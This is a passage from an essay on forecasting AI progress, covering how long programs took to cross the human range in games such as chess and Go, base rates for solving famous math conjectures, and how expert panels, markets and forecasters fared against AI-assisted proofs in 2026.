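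The remaining games involve hidden information or negotiation. The poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals in January 2017. In Stratego, where players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three of an online ranking in 2022, but no program was stronger than the best humans until 2025. In Diplomacy, seven players make and break alliances. Meta's program Cicero finished in the top 10% of regular players in an online league in 2022, a strong result but not a win over champions.

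### How long programs took to cross the human range

The last column of the table shows how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Most of the figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about AI.

Chess has the best data because its players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by d points should score, on average,

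1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. Beginners are rated around 800, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. Rybka's 2902 in 2006 put it 51 points above Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, for an expected score of 57%. Since programs and people earn their ratings mostly against different opponents, even this comparison is approximate.

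If the first complete chess program was rated 800 in 1957, programs gained about 43 points a year until they passed the best humans in 2006. The best program of 2020 was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since then, so the pace changed little at the human level. Programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion because the two levels are some 2,100 points apart. The starting point is uncertain, however, because AI Impacts could find no evidence for the 800 rating. Another chart, also unsourced, puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would lower the earlier pace to about 34 points a year.

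Both the start and the end of the crossing are harder to date in Go. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 but cannot say when they passed them, so she gives the crossing time as "over 30 years". For the end date she uses May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October, a later version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, which is a lead of about 360 Elo points. Even if the May version had been 360 points weaker than Ke Jie, the later version would have been his equal.

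In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beating a new player to playing at a high professional level. He counts from the original game's release in 1998, because programmers thought a bot could have beaten a new player from the start. He stops at the win over Komincz, so the estimate doesn't include the time needed to reach the very top level.

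The crossing seems to get shorter with each game that programs took up later, from 49 years in chess to 20 in StarCraft. This may reflect better methods and hardware, but the way the list was made would produce the same pattern. The list includes only completed crossings, so a game that programs took up late can appear only if its crossing was short. If programs had entered a game in 1998 and taken as long as they did in chess, they would not finish until 2047, too late for a list compiled in 2020.

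Outside traditional games, AI has sometimes crossed the range of human performance very quickly. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that image recognition took 3 years to go from untrained to trained human level. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016) reports that programs were near human level on old Atari video games only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016 their average score was around six times the human one, though they still fell short in a few games. A forecaster who expected AI to stay near human level for a long time before pulling ahead, as it did in chess, would have been wrong about Atari.

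### How far to trust six gaps

The six gaps between wins average just under 8 years, with a median of 5. Their standard deviation is about 7.5 years, almost the same as the average, as it would be if the waits were exponential, but six gaps are only weak evidence that they are. Even if the waits are exponential, the 80% confidence range for their true average is roughly 5 to 15 years.

The gaps also depend on what counts as success. If a program must be about as good as the best human, rather than win one match, the dates are 1994 for checkers, about 1995 for backgammon, 2006 for chess and 2017 for Go. The gap before Go then shrinks from nineteen years to eleven, and the gap before chess grows from three years to eleven.

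The average gap also depends on which games are counted. A program beat the world champion at Othello in 1997, and another beat a team of the Scrabble world champion and runner-up in 1998. Adding those two results lowers the average gap to under six years. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis 2016), the announcement of DeepMind's Go program, lists IBM's 2011 victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as a milestone. Including it would split the long gap before Go into gaps of fourteen and five years.

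Such lists favour games in which a program has won. Bridge is usually missing, although programmers began work on it in the early 1960s. In 1990 the champion Zia Mahmood offered a million pounds to anyone whose program could beat him. He withdrew the prize after a computer came close to beating him and his partner over fourteen deals in 1998. Two decades later, no program had beaten top pairs at the full game.

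The wins are also not independent. After Deep Blue won, researchers who had concentrated on chess turned to other games. DeepMind built both AlphaGo and AlphaStar, using related methods, so the cluster from 2016 to 2018 provides less evidence than three independent successes would. The list does show that champion-level results don't arrive at regular intervals, because no reasonable choice of dates makes the gaps similar. But it is too small and too selectively chosen to give a base rate for AI breakthroughs in general.

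### What general models could do by 2026

Nearly every program in the table was built for a single game. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, could learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. It still needed separate training for each game. A general model such as Claude is trained mainly on text, and researchers can have it play a game for which it has had no special training.

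The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made two forecasts about such models in January and scored them in August. The first was an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, a model would match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of about the same difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about fifty hours, close to the time a child might need.

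The second forecast gave a 20% chance that a model would match a top player with fifty hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game. By August no model had done so. In one project, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of twenty-one runs two levels higher, even though their developers had given them software designed for the game. The agents had probably practiced less than the human in the forecast, but the blog's author doubted that more practice would have closed the gap.

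Specialised programs were already beating StarCraft professionals in 2018, while general models in 2026 had only recently finished a children's game. Both facts are consistent with rapid progress, but a forecast of when "AI" will master a game can be off by many years if the forecaster doesn't specify whether the system is specialised or general.

### Go: the late guesses

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. The weaker player may start with extra stones to even out the game, so players often measure differences in strength in stones. Amateurs rise through the kyu ranks and then the dan ranks, while professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps.

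Chess programs succeeded by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. This method fails in Go because each turn offers too many moves, and Go programs stayed weak for decades. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine) that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. That may have been true, but it didn't show how fast the programs were improving. In 2001 specialists in computer games still expected a computer victory to take many decades, but it came in 2016, nineteen years after Hut's remark.

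Around 2006 programmers found a better method, *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program tries a move, plays the rest of the game quickly and more or less at random, and records who won. It repeats this many thousands of times, giving more trials to the moves that have done well so far. Communications of the ACM reported that programs that had recently been unable to compete even with amateurs came close to the best professionals on a small 9 by 9 board, and could give experienced players a decent game on the full-size board.

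Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, guessed in 2007 that Go would take about ten more years, which was almost exactly right. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, also guessed ten years, but it took two. Coulom added that he did not like making predictions. He knew more about Go programs than almost anybody, and their recent record gave him some reason for caution. Programs had beaten strong professionals in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but with the same four-stone head start each time. Later in 2014 a strong German amateur beat Crazy Stone in an even match.

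A show of hands from June 2012 has become a popular example of expert error. Many Turing Award winners were at a meeting in San Francisco for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. A moderator asked them and the other attendees when a computer would beat the best humans at Go, starting at ninety years and going down ten years at a time. When he asked who expected it in under ten years, only one person raised a hand, and the room laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the era, less than four years later.

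The audience was clearly too pessimistic, but the vote is a poor measure of how pessimistic. Some people seem to have understood "ninety years" to mean within ninety years, and others to mean in about ninety years. Someone who expected a win in eight years should have raised a hand at every step under the first reading, but under the second might have raised it at "ten years" and lowered it when the moderator asked about less than ten. Many people never raised a hand. The first person to answer, the computer chess pioneer Ken Thompson, had also warned the room against optimism.

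DeepMind's claim to have beaten expectations has a similar weakness. Silver and Hassabis wrote in the 2016 announcement that experts had expected the wait to last at least another ten years, and Hassabis repeated in 2026 that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim, which reporters usually supported by quoting Coulom. Others did share Coulom's view. Kierulf, a longtime developer of Go software, admits in *Google’s AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player* (2016) that he had expected at least five more years and more likely ten. Two weeks before the announcement, he was still urging podcast listeners to learn the game before computers conquered it. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional the previous October, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until its paper was ready.

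### Go: the close guesses

Several people made much better forecasts about Go. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years, which was about one year too early. In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Experts at a gathering on game AI around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

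| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | about 10 years | 9 years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | about 10 years | 2 years |
| Michael Bowling | early 2015 | 5 years at most | 1 year |

A simple rule of thumb would also have given roughly the right date. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for decades. In June 2012 the program Zen ranked as a 5-dan amateur on a popular Go server, and the best professionals were probably less than five stones stronger. At that rate, a program would beat the best humans by about 2017. Using a different ranking system could shift that date by a year or two either way. The calculation uses only facts available in 2012, but this version was written after AlphaGo's win, when it was already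 clear which rule would work.

Yamashita's forecast deserves slightly less credit for another reason. Progress in the programs' rankings slowed after 2011. Brundage thinks that if Yamashita had repeated the exercise around the start of 2015, before another burst of progress in the weeks leading up to the announcement, he would probably have moved his date later, making the forecast less accurate. Even so, Brundage doubts that an extrapolation made at any point in those years would have given ten years or more. The four-stone results support him, because closing a gap of four stones at the old pace would have taken only about four years.

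The people who forecast well had a measure of progress and knew where the champions stood on it. Hut had only an impression of how weak the programs were. Coulom also had the measure, but he may have given too much weight to two or three years without visible progress.

### What AlphaGo added

Early work toward the advance that broke the pattern was already public. Alex Irpan, who had spent two university semesters on Monte Carlo tree search, wrote the day after the announcement that he was impressed but not surprised. In December 2014 DeepMind had published a paper on a neural network that predicted an expert's next move from the board position. The network was right 55.2% of the time, took only milliseconds where other programs searched for seconds, and played respectably with no search at all. The obvious next step was to combine such a network with tree search without making the search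 too slow. In fairness to Coulom, Irpan added that Coulom had made his ten-year guess before this paper appeared.

AlphaGo took that step with two kinds of network. Its *policy network* suggests promising moves, so that the search can ignore most of the others. DeepMind first trained it on human games and then improved it by having it play against itself. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. Programmers had long failed to write good rules for judging Go positions, so DeepMind instead trained this network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played to the end. According to Kierulf, the value network was a little less accurate than playing out the position with the best policy network, but it needed 15,000 times less computation.

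During a game, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout, and the two together worked better than either alone. Kierulf had correctly expected tree search to be essential, but had wrongly thought that a champion program would also need more methods specific to Go.

AlphaGo's policy network gained more from playing against itself than from studying human games. Before self-play, it predicted expert moves 55.4% of the time, hardly better than the 2014 network. Afterwards, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without searching ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 660 points.

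DeepMind also used far more computing power than its rivals. The single-machine version of AlphaGo ran on 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, which suit neural networks. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and the largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Training took about a month on 50 graphics processors. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival Go program.

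### Was the jump smaller than it looked?

The day before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that people should be at least slightly less impressed by AlphaGo once they allowed for these resources. His best evidence came from DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo on different hardware. With one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Adding hardware raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional. The widely reported chart showing AlphaGo far above earlier programs therefore compared a large, expensive project with small, cheap ones.

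He also adjusted for AlphaGo's training data and its team. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, which might account for part of its strength. It also had a big team that included specialists in computer Go, so Deep Blue, another large corporate project, would be a fairer comparison. Other programs had been improving quickly too. Facebook's had climbed two or three amateur ranks within a few months by adding its own neural networks.

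The argument about hardware is persuasive, but a large budget doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's success. Self-play improved its network by some 660 points even though the network did no searching during games, so the extra processors used in play cannot explain that gain. Brundage himself noted that AlphaGo without tree search beat every existing program that used it. His caution about human data also turned out to matter less than it might have, because in October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from random play with no human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

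Adjusting for effort explains why forecasters misjudged the date of the win, but it would not have let them predict it. If progress per unit of effort was ordinary, the surprise was how much effort went in at once. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess that a rich company would soon put hundreds of chips and more than a dozen specialists on Go. Brundage replies that people could always have allowed for some such effort, and that those who expected Google to speed things up evidently did. But the date of the win depended on when that effort started, which nobody outside the company knew in advance.

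Brundage also made his own forecast from the hardware tests, which had given AlphaGo 2 seconds per move. He extended the relation between the number of graphics processors and AlphaGo's rating to the equivalent of about 5 minutes per move, closer to what the match would allow. That put AlphaGo at around 3500, about Lee Sedol's level, before counting any improvements since October. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. It won the match four games to one.

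### Chess: early, then late

The best-known forecasting errors in chess include both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic predictions. When Simon predicted that a computer would win the world championship within ten years, he and his colleague Allen Newell were already working on a chess program, but there was very little evidence of how hard the problem would be. The first complete program had only just appeared and may have been no better than a human beginner. A decade later the best-known program, MIT's Mac Hack, was still far weaker than a world champion. According to Dr. Dobb's, it became notorious for beating Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI.

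Ken Thompson had far better evidence. He helped build Belle, the first machine to earn the title of master in the United States, and in 1982 he published a study of how a program's strength rises as it searches more moves ahead. By his own account, someone asked the participants at a world computer chess championship around 1980 when a program would beat the human champion, and everyone except him was far too optimistic. He answered 2011. Deep Blue won in 1997, so the wait he had put at about thirty-one years lasted about seventeen. Thompson told this story to the Turing centenary audience in 2012, just before they raised their hands about Go.

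## How long mathematical problems stay open, and what AI changed in 2026

Mathematics offers a longer record of gaps than games do. Each gap runs from the year someone states a conjecture to the year someone proves or refutes it, and mathematicians seldom argue for long about whether a proof is correct. Two studies used such dates to estimate how long famous problems stay open, both before AI could do research mathematics. In 2025, a panel of forecasters estimated when AI would help to solve one of six celebrated problems. AI had helped to solve two of them within fifteen months of the survey's close, which provided an unusually clear test of both base rates and expert forecasts.

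### Counting the open problems too

Averaging the times that solved problems took underestimates how long problems stay open, because it leaves out the unsolved ones, which include many of the longest waits. Hisano and Sornette recount that Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland did something close to this in *New Scientist* in December 2010. From 18 solved problems, they estimated a roughly even chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, is still open.

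Statisticians can include unsolved problems when estimating how long problems stay open by using the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. Suppose mathematicians solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 30 and 80 years, and the other two are still open at ages 20 and 100. At age 10, one of the five is solved, so 80% remain open. Only three conjectures can be followed to age 30, when one of them is solved, so the estimated share still open falls to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%. At age 80, one of the last two is solved, which leaves 27%. The estimated share first falls below one half at age 80, so the estimated median wait is 80 years, compared with 30 years for the solved problems alone.

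AI Impacts applied this method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which it collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. At that half-life, a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year, and the average wait is 169 years.

Bergal gives several reasons for caution. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old problems look easier than they were. Conjectures also become famous by staying unsolved, which makes the whole list look harder than mathematics in general. And the far end of the curve depends on only a few old conjectures. The bias towards hard problems matters little when forecasting another famous problem, since that one probably became famous in the same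 way. But applying the 117 years to an ordinary open question in a research paper would be badly misleading.

### One per cent a year, and the growth behind it

Hisano and Sornette worked from Wikipedia's list of conjectures two years before AI Impacts began. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. Most of the data fitted a constant 1% chance of a conjecture being settled each year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. Three other families of curve fitted about as well, so the data were not enough to determine whether the rate stays constant as a problem ages. They also suspected that the list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove.

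Their main warning was that growth in the number of new conjectures also makes the typical wait look too short in a sample of solved problems. The number of new conjectures on the list rose by about 2% a year, which triples it every 55 years. Few of the solved problems were open for a hundred years, partly because people posed only about a seventh as many conjectures a hundred years earlier. If every conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the average wait would be 100 years, but the average among those already solved would be about 33 years.

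The number of mathematicians was also growing, probably faster than the world's population, which rose by 1.8% a year. Yet individual famous problems were apparently not being solved any faster. One explanation is that the extra mathematicians also posed extra problems, so the number of people per problem stayed about the same. Hisano and Sornette assumed this in their simulation, but the ratio could still change. A critic had already objected in *New Scientist* in February 2011 that the rate at which problems were solved could not be expected to hold over decades, because the number of mathematicians was growing and their tools were improving.

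Hisano and Sornette ended with their own best guess for P versus NP, a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is exactly what a constant 1% a year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when the question was first stated precisely. That would be the right forecast if made in 1971. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 years, and under a memoryless wait those years don't make a later solution any more likely, so the chance for the remaining twelve years was only about 11%.

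### What the LEAP panel expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven open problems. Grigori Perelman solved one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002. The other six were still open when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI.

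Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public on how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60% respectively, and the other groups gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter giving 10% or less.

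The two studies of conjectures provide a comparison. If each of six problems has a chance r of being solved each year, the chance that at least one is solved within t years is 1 − exp(−6rt). In the table, r is 0.6% to 1%, t starts in September 2025, and each date means the end of that year. The last column gives forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who explained his reasoning in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

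| By the end of | Old human rate | Median LEAP expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8–13% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 17–27% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 42–60% | 60% | 80% |

At all three dates, the median expert's forecast fell within the range implied by the historical rate at which people solved open problems. The match is partly a coincidence, since that rate counts a solution by anybody, while LEAP's question required AI to have contributed. It also came from averaging two groups of forecasters. According to LEAP, many of the low forecasters argued from base rates, while the high forecasters mostly ignored them or thought AI had made them irrelevant.

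Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the Clay Institute's seven problems in 25 years. That is about 0.65% a year for each problem, which agrees well with the two larger studies. Mayland suggested a lower rate because the problems had been around for about a century on average and only one had been solved. But the institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so none could have been solved before then, and only the years since can be used to estimate the rate.

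LEAP's rules complicate the test because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. AI would count as having "substantially assisted" only if a panel of five specialists agreed that its part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Mayland noticed that the two-year wait almost ruled out 2027, since a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to recognition.

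Under these rules, a proof from 2026 cannot make the answer for 2027 "yes". Mayland's 2% will probably score better than the median expert's 10%, although AI advanced much faster than either expected. The answer for 2030 is still open. In late 2026, the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided whether to award its prize for a proof found with AI, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Judging how well the panel foresaw AI's ability in mathematics therefore requires looking at when the proofs appeared.

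The panellists also had two public statements to consider. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. In June the Clay Institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. Panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts either left him out or dismissed him as a company executive. The solution came from OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, in September 2026, about two months after the period Hassabis gave had ended. Mayland's higher forecast for 2030 rested mainly on taking Hassabis's statement seriously.

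### Five results in six months

AI's first steady run of new results came from the Erdős problems, questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Manchester mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom marked 111 problems as solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of these years earlier. In January 2026, an undergraduate and a friend who had left college got OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one that nobody had solved. That month, a DeepMind team reported that it had run its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open problems, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

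Much older and more important problems then began to fall.

| Problem | Posed | Settled | Answer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May 2026 | False | 80 years |
| Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions | 1939 | July 2026 | False | 87 years |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1930s | 8 September 2026 | Smooth flow can break down | About 90 years |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | About 1999 | 26 October 2026 | False | About 27 years |
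| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November 2026 | True | 167 years |

The unit distance conjecture limits how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a number of points in a plane. Mathematicians generally believed it, but an internal OpenAI model built a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known award, wrote that he would have recommended the paper on the counterexample to a leading journal without hesitation. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic announced in a tweet that Claude Fable had found a counterexample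 to this conjecture.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found a flow that develops a singularity, a point where the smoothness fails. OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The company said the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

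Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted closely related results on the same day, and a dispute over credit followed. In November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. When two groups reach similar results within days of each other, the available methods had probably become good enough to solve the problem shortly before, and neither group's timing was due to one person's chance inspiration.

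In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models and then Anthropic's disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about making logical formulas true, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. This is a stronger form of the belief that P does not equal NP, so disproving it leaves P versus NP open. But the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, quoted in Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026), said that his colleagues should probably give P = NP a little more weight.

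### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude soon stopped working on it and turned to the related question of how large a share of the zeros can be proved to lie on the line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do. After 650 failed ideas, Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

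On 12 August, Howlett wrote in *Scientific American* (*No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*) that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Howlett that even an optimist could see "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. Alpöge released a proof a hundred days later.

Maynard was talking about particular approaches, and the proof followed a different one. In August, an expert could have judged every known approach correctly and still had no way to foresee this one. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with an announcement by OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from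 calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The finished proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the next day.

Forecasters expected a much longer wait. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement four months later, so it was still off by about nine years. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Superforecasters interviewed by FRI gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the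 year.

A separate Metaculus (2024) question was about when an AI working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was also 2035 in mid-2026, but it had only 17 forecasters, who put a 26.5% chance on a date before 2030.

Claude did no better when asked around the same time for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A rate of 0.6% to 1% a year gives 0.07% to 0.11% for 40 days, so Claude's answer was close to the old human rate. When Claude reviewed the mistake, it identified its biggest error as not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

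In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that there would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The old rates gave Schwartz a 1% to 2% chance of winning, so by those rates the bet strongly favored Litt. Schwartz won $200 with 41 days to spare. That is a narrow margin over two years, and a single bet is weak evidence about whether even odds were reasonable in 2024.

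A social media user, Myk, came even closer in a mock chronicle posted in July 2026, in which the hypothesis fell on 21 November 2026, one day after Alpöge's release. It also had Gödel's incompleteness theorem falling the following February. Many people post invented dates, and readers hear only about the one that matched.

Newspapers have also repeated a forecast by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, but it is not reliable enough to score as it stands, because accounts of it differ and none names the interview or talk in which he made it. Mowshowitz relays an October quotation in which Tao says "maybe 2050". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports him suggesting that people and AI might solve the problem by 2050, while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports him ruling out a solution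 before 2050. Tao's March 2026 remarks to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel can be traced to Patel's *Terence Tao*. He said there that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, but he did not say what year he expected one.

Prediction markets on the next Clay award moved somewhat earlier than the experts. They put the chance of an award before 2029 at 17% in April 2026, according to Octagon AI, and at 33% in June, after the unit distance result, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*. Even in April 2025, a play-money market, *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved before 2030?*, stood at 47%, more than twice the probability the LEAP experts gave for AI a few months later. That market would also have counted a proof by people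 working alone, but at the old human rate the chance of one was only about 15% to 25%.

### Which assumption failed

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the forecasters' error. At the old rates, the chance that two or more of the six open Millennium problems would be solved between mid-September 2025 and 20 November 2026 was between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 500. The Millennium list is a fair sample because the Clay Institute fixed it in 2000 without considering which problems would be easy for AI. A list of the most impressive results of 2026 would be biased, because it would include only solved problems.

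The old base rate describes the past well. AI Impacts' conjectures, Hisano and Sornette's dates and the Clay list since 2000 all give an open problem between a 0.6% and 1% chance of being solved each year. Even Gott's rule, which uses only the age of the problem, gave the 166-year-old Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being solved in the following year. But all four estimates describe a period when people did the mathematics, and their agreement was no evidence that this would continue.

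The assumption that the rate would stay constant failed. Two solutions in about seven problem-years (six problems for a year, then five for ten weeks) suggest a new rate of 29% a year for each problem. Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the 80% confidence range runs from 8% to 77%, but even its lower end is eight times the higher of the old estimates.

The amount of effort spent on famous problems changed first. Howlett writes that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they saw it as a waste of their time. It therefore stayed open partly because few of them worked on it, as well as because it was hard. Claude had no career to protect, and Anthropic could assign up to 60 agents to check its ideas. When OpenAI put 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, it added far more attempts in a week than the field was used to, while the number of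 famous problems stayed the same. This upset the rough balance between mathematicians and problems that may have kept the rate of human solutions steady for two centuries.

AI may also have done well where people had been trying to prove conjectures that were false. Three of the five conjectures in the table turned out to be false. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture spend more time trying to prove it than trying to disprove it, which is partly why such problems stayed open so long. Nobody has measured how much this mattered in 2026, and it cannot explain the result on the Riemann hypothesis, which nearly everyone expected to be true.

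Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The manuscript is more than 900 pages long, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the proof turns out to be correct, it would weaken the case that AI made the whole difference. The hypothesis would soon have been proved without AI, and one of the two solutions would count as an ordinary, if lucky, success at the rate problems were solved before AI.

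A forecaster in September 2025 could have allowed for the change without predicting it. If they had given a 10% chance that AI was about to raise the solution rate to 30% a year for each problem, and otherwise trusted the old figures, their forecast for at least one solution by 20 November 2026 would have been about 14%. The old rates alone gave 4% to 7%. Nearly two-thirds of the 14% comes from the unlikely case that AI would raise the rate. The forecast therefore depended much less on whether the human rate was 0.6% or 1% than on whether that rate still applied.

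The panel's high forecasters cited AI's gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 as evidence on that second point. The low forecasters replied, with some reason, that a problem meant for gifted students to solve in an afternoon is a different kind of challenge from one that can take a whole career. They also noted that AI still solved fewer than 10% of the hardest questions on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By the summer of 2026 the evidence was much stronger. DeepMind's success rate on open Erdős problems had risen from 4 in 700 in January to 9 in 353 in May, although the two teams tested different sets of problems. These figures showed that the hazard was rising, but nobody could predict from them when AI would be able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew how much harder it was than an Erdős problem, or whether difficulty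 for people was the right scale.

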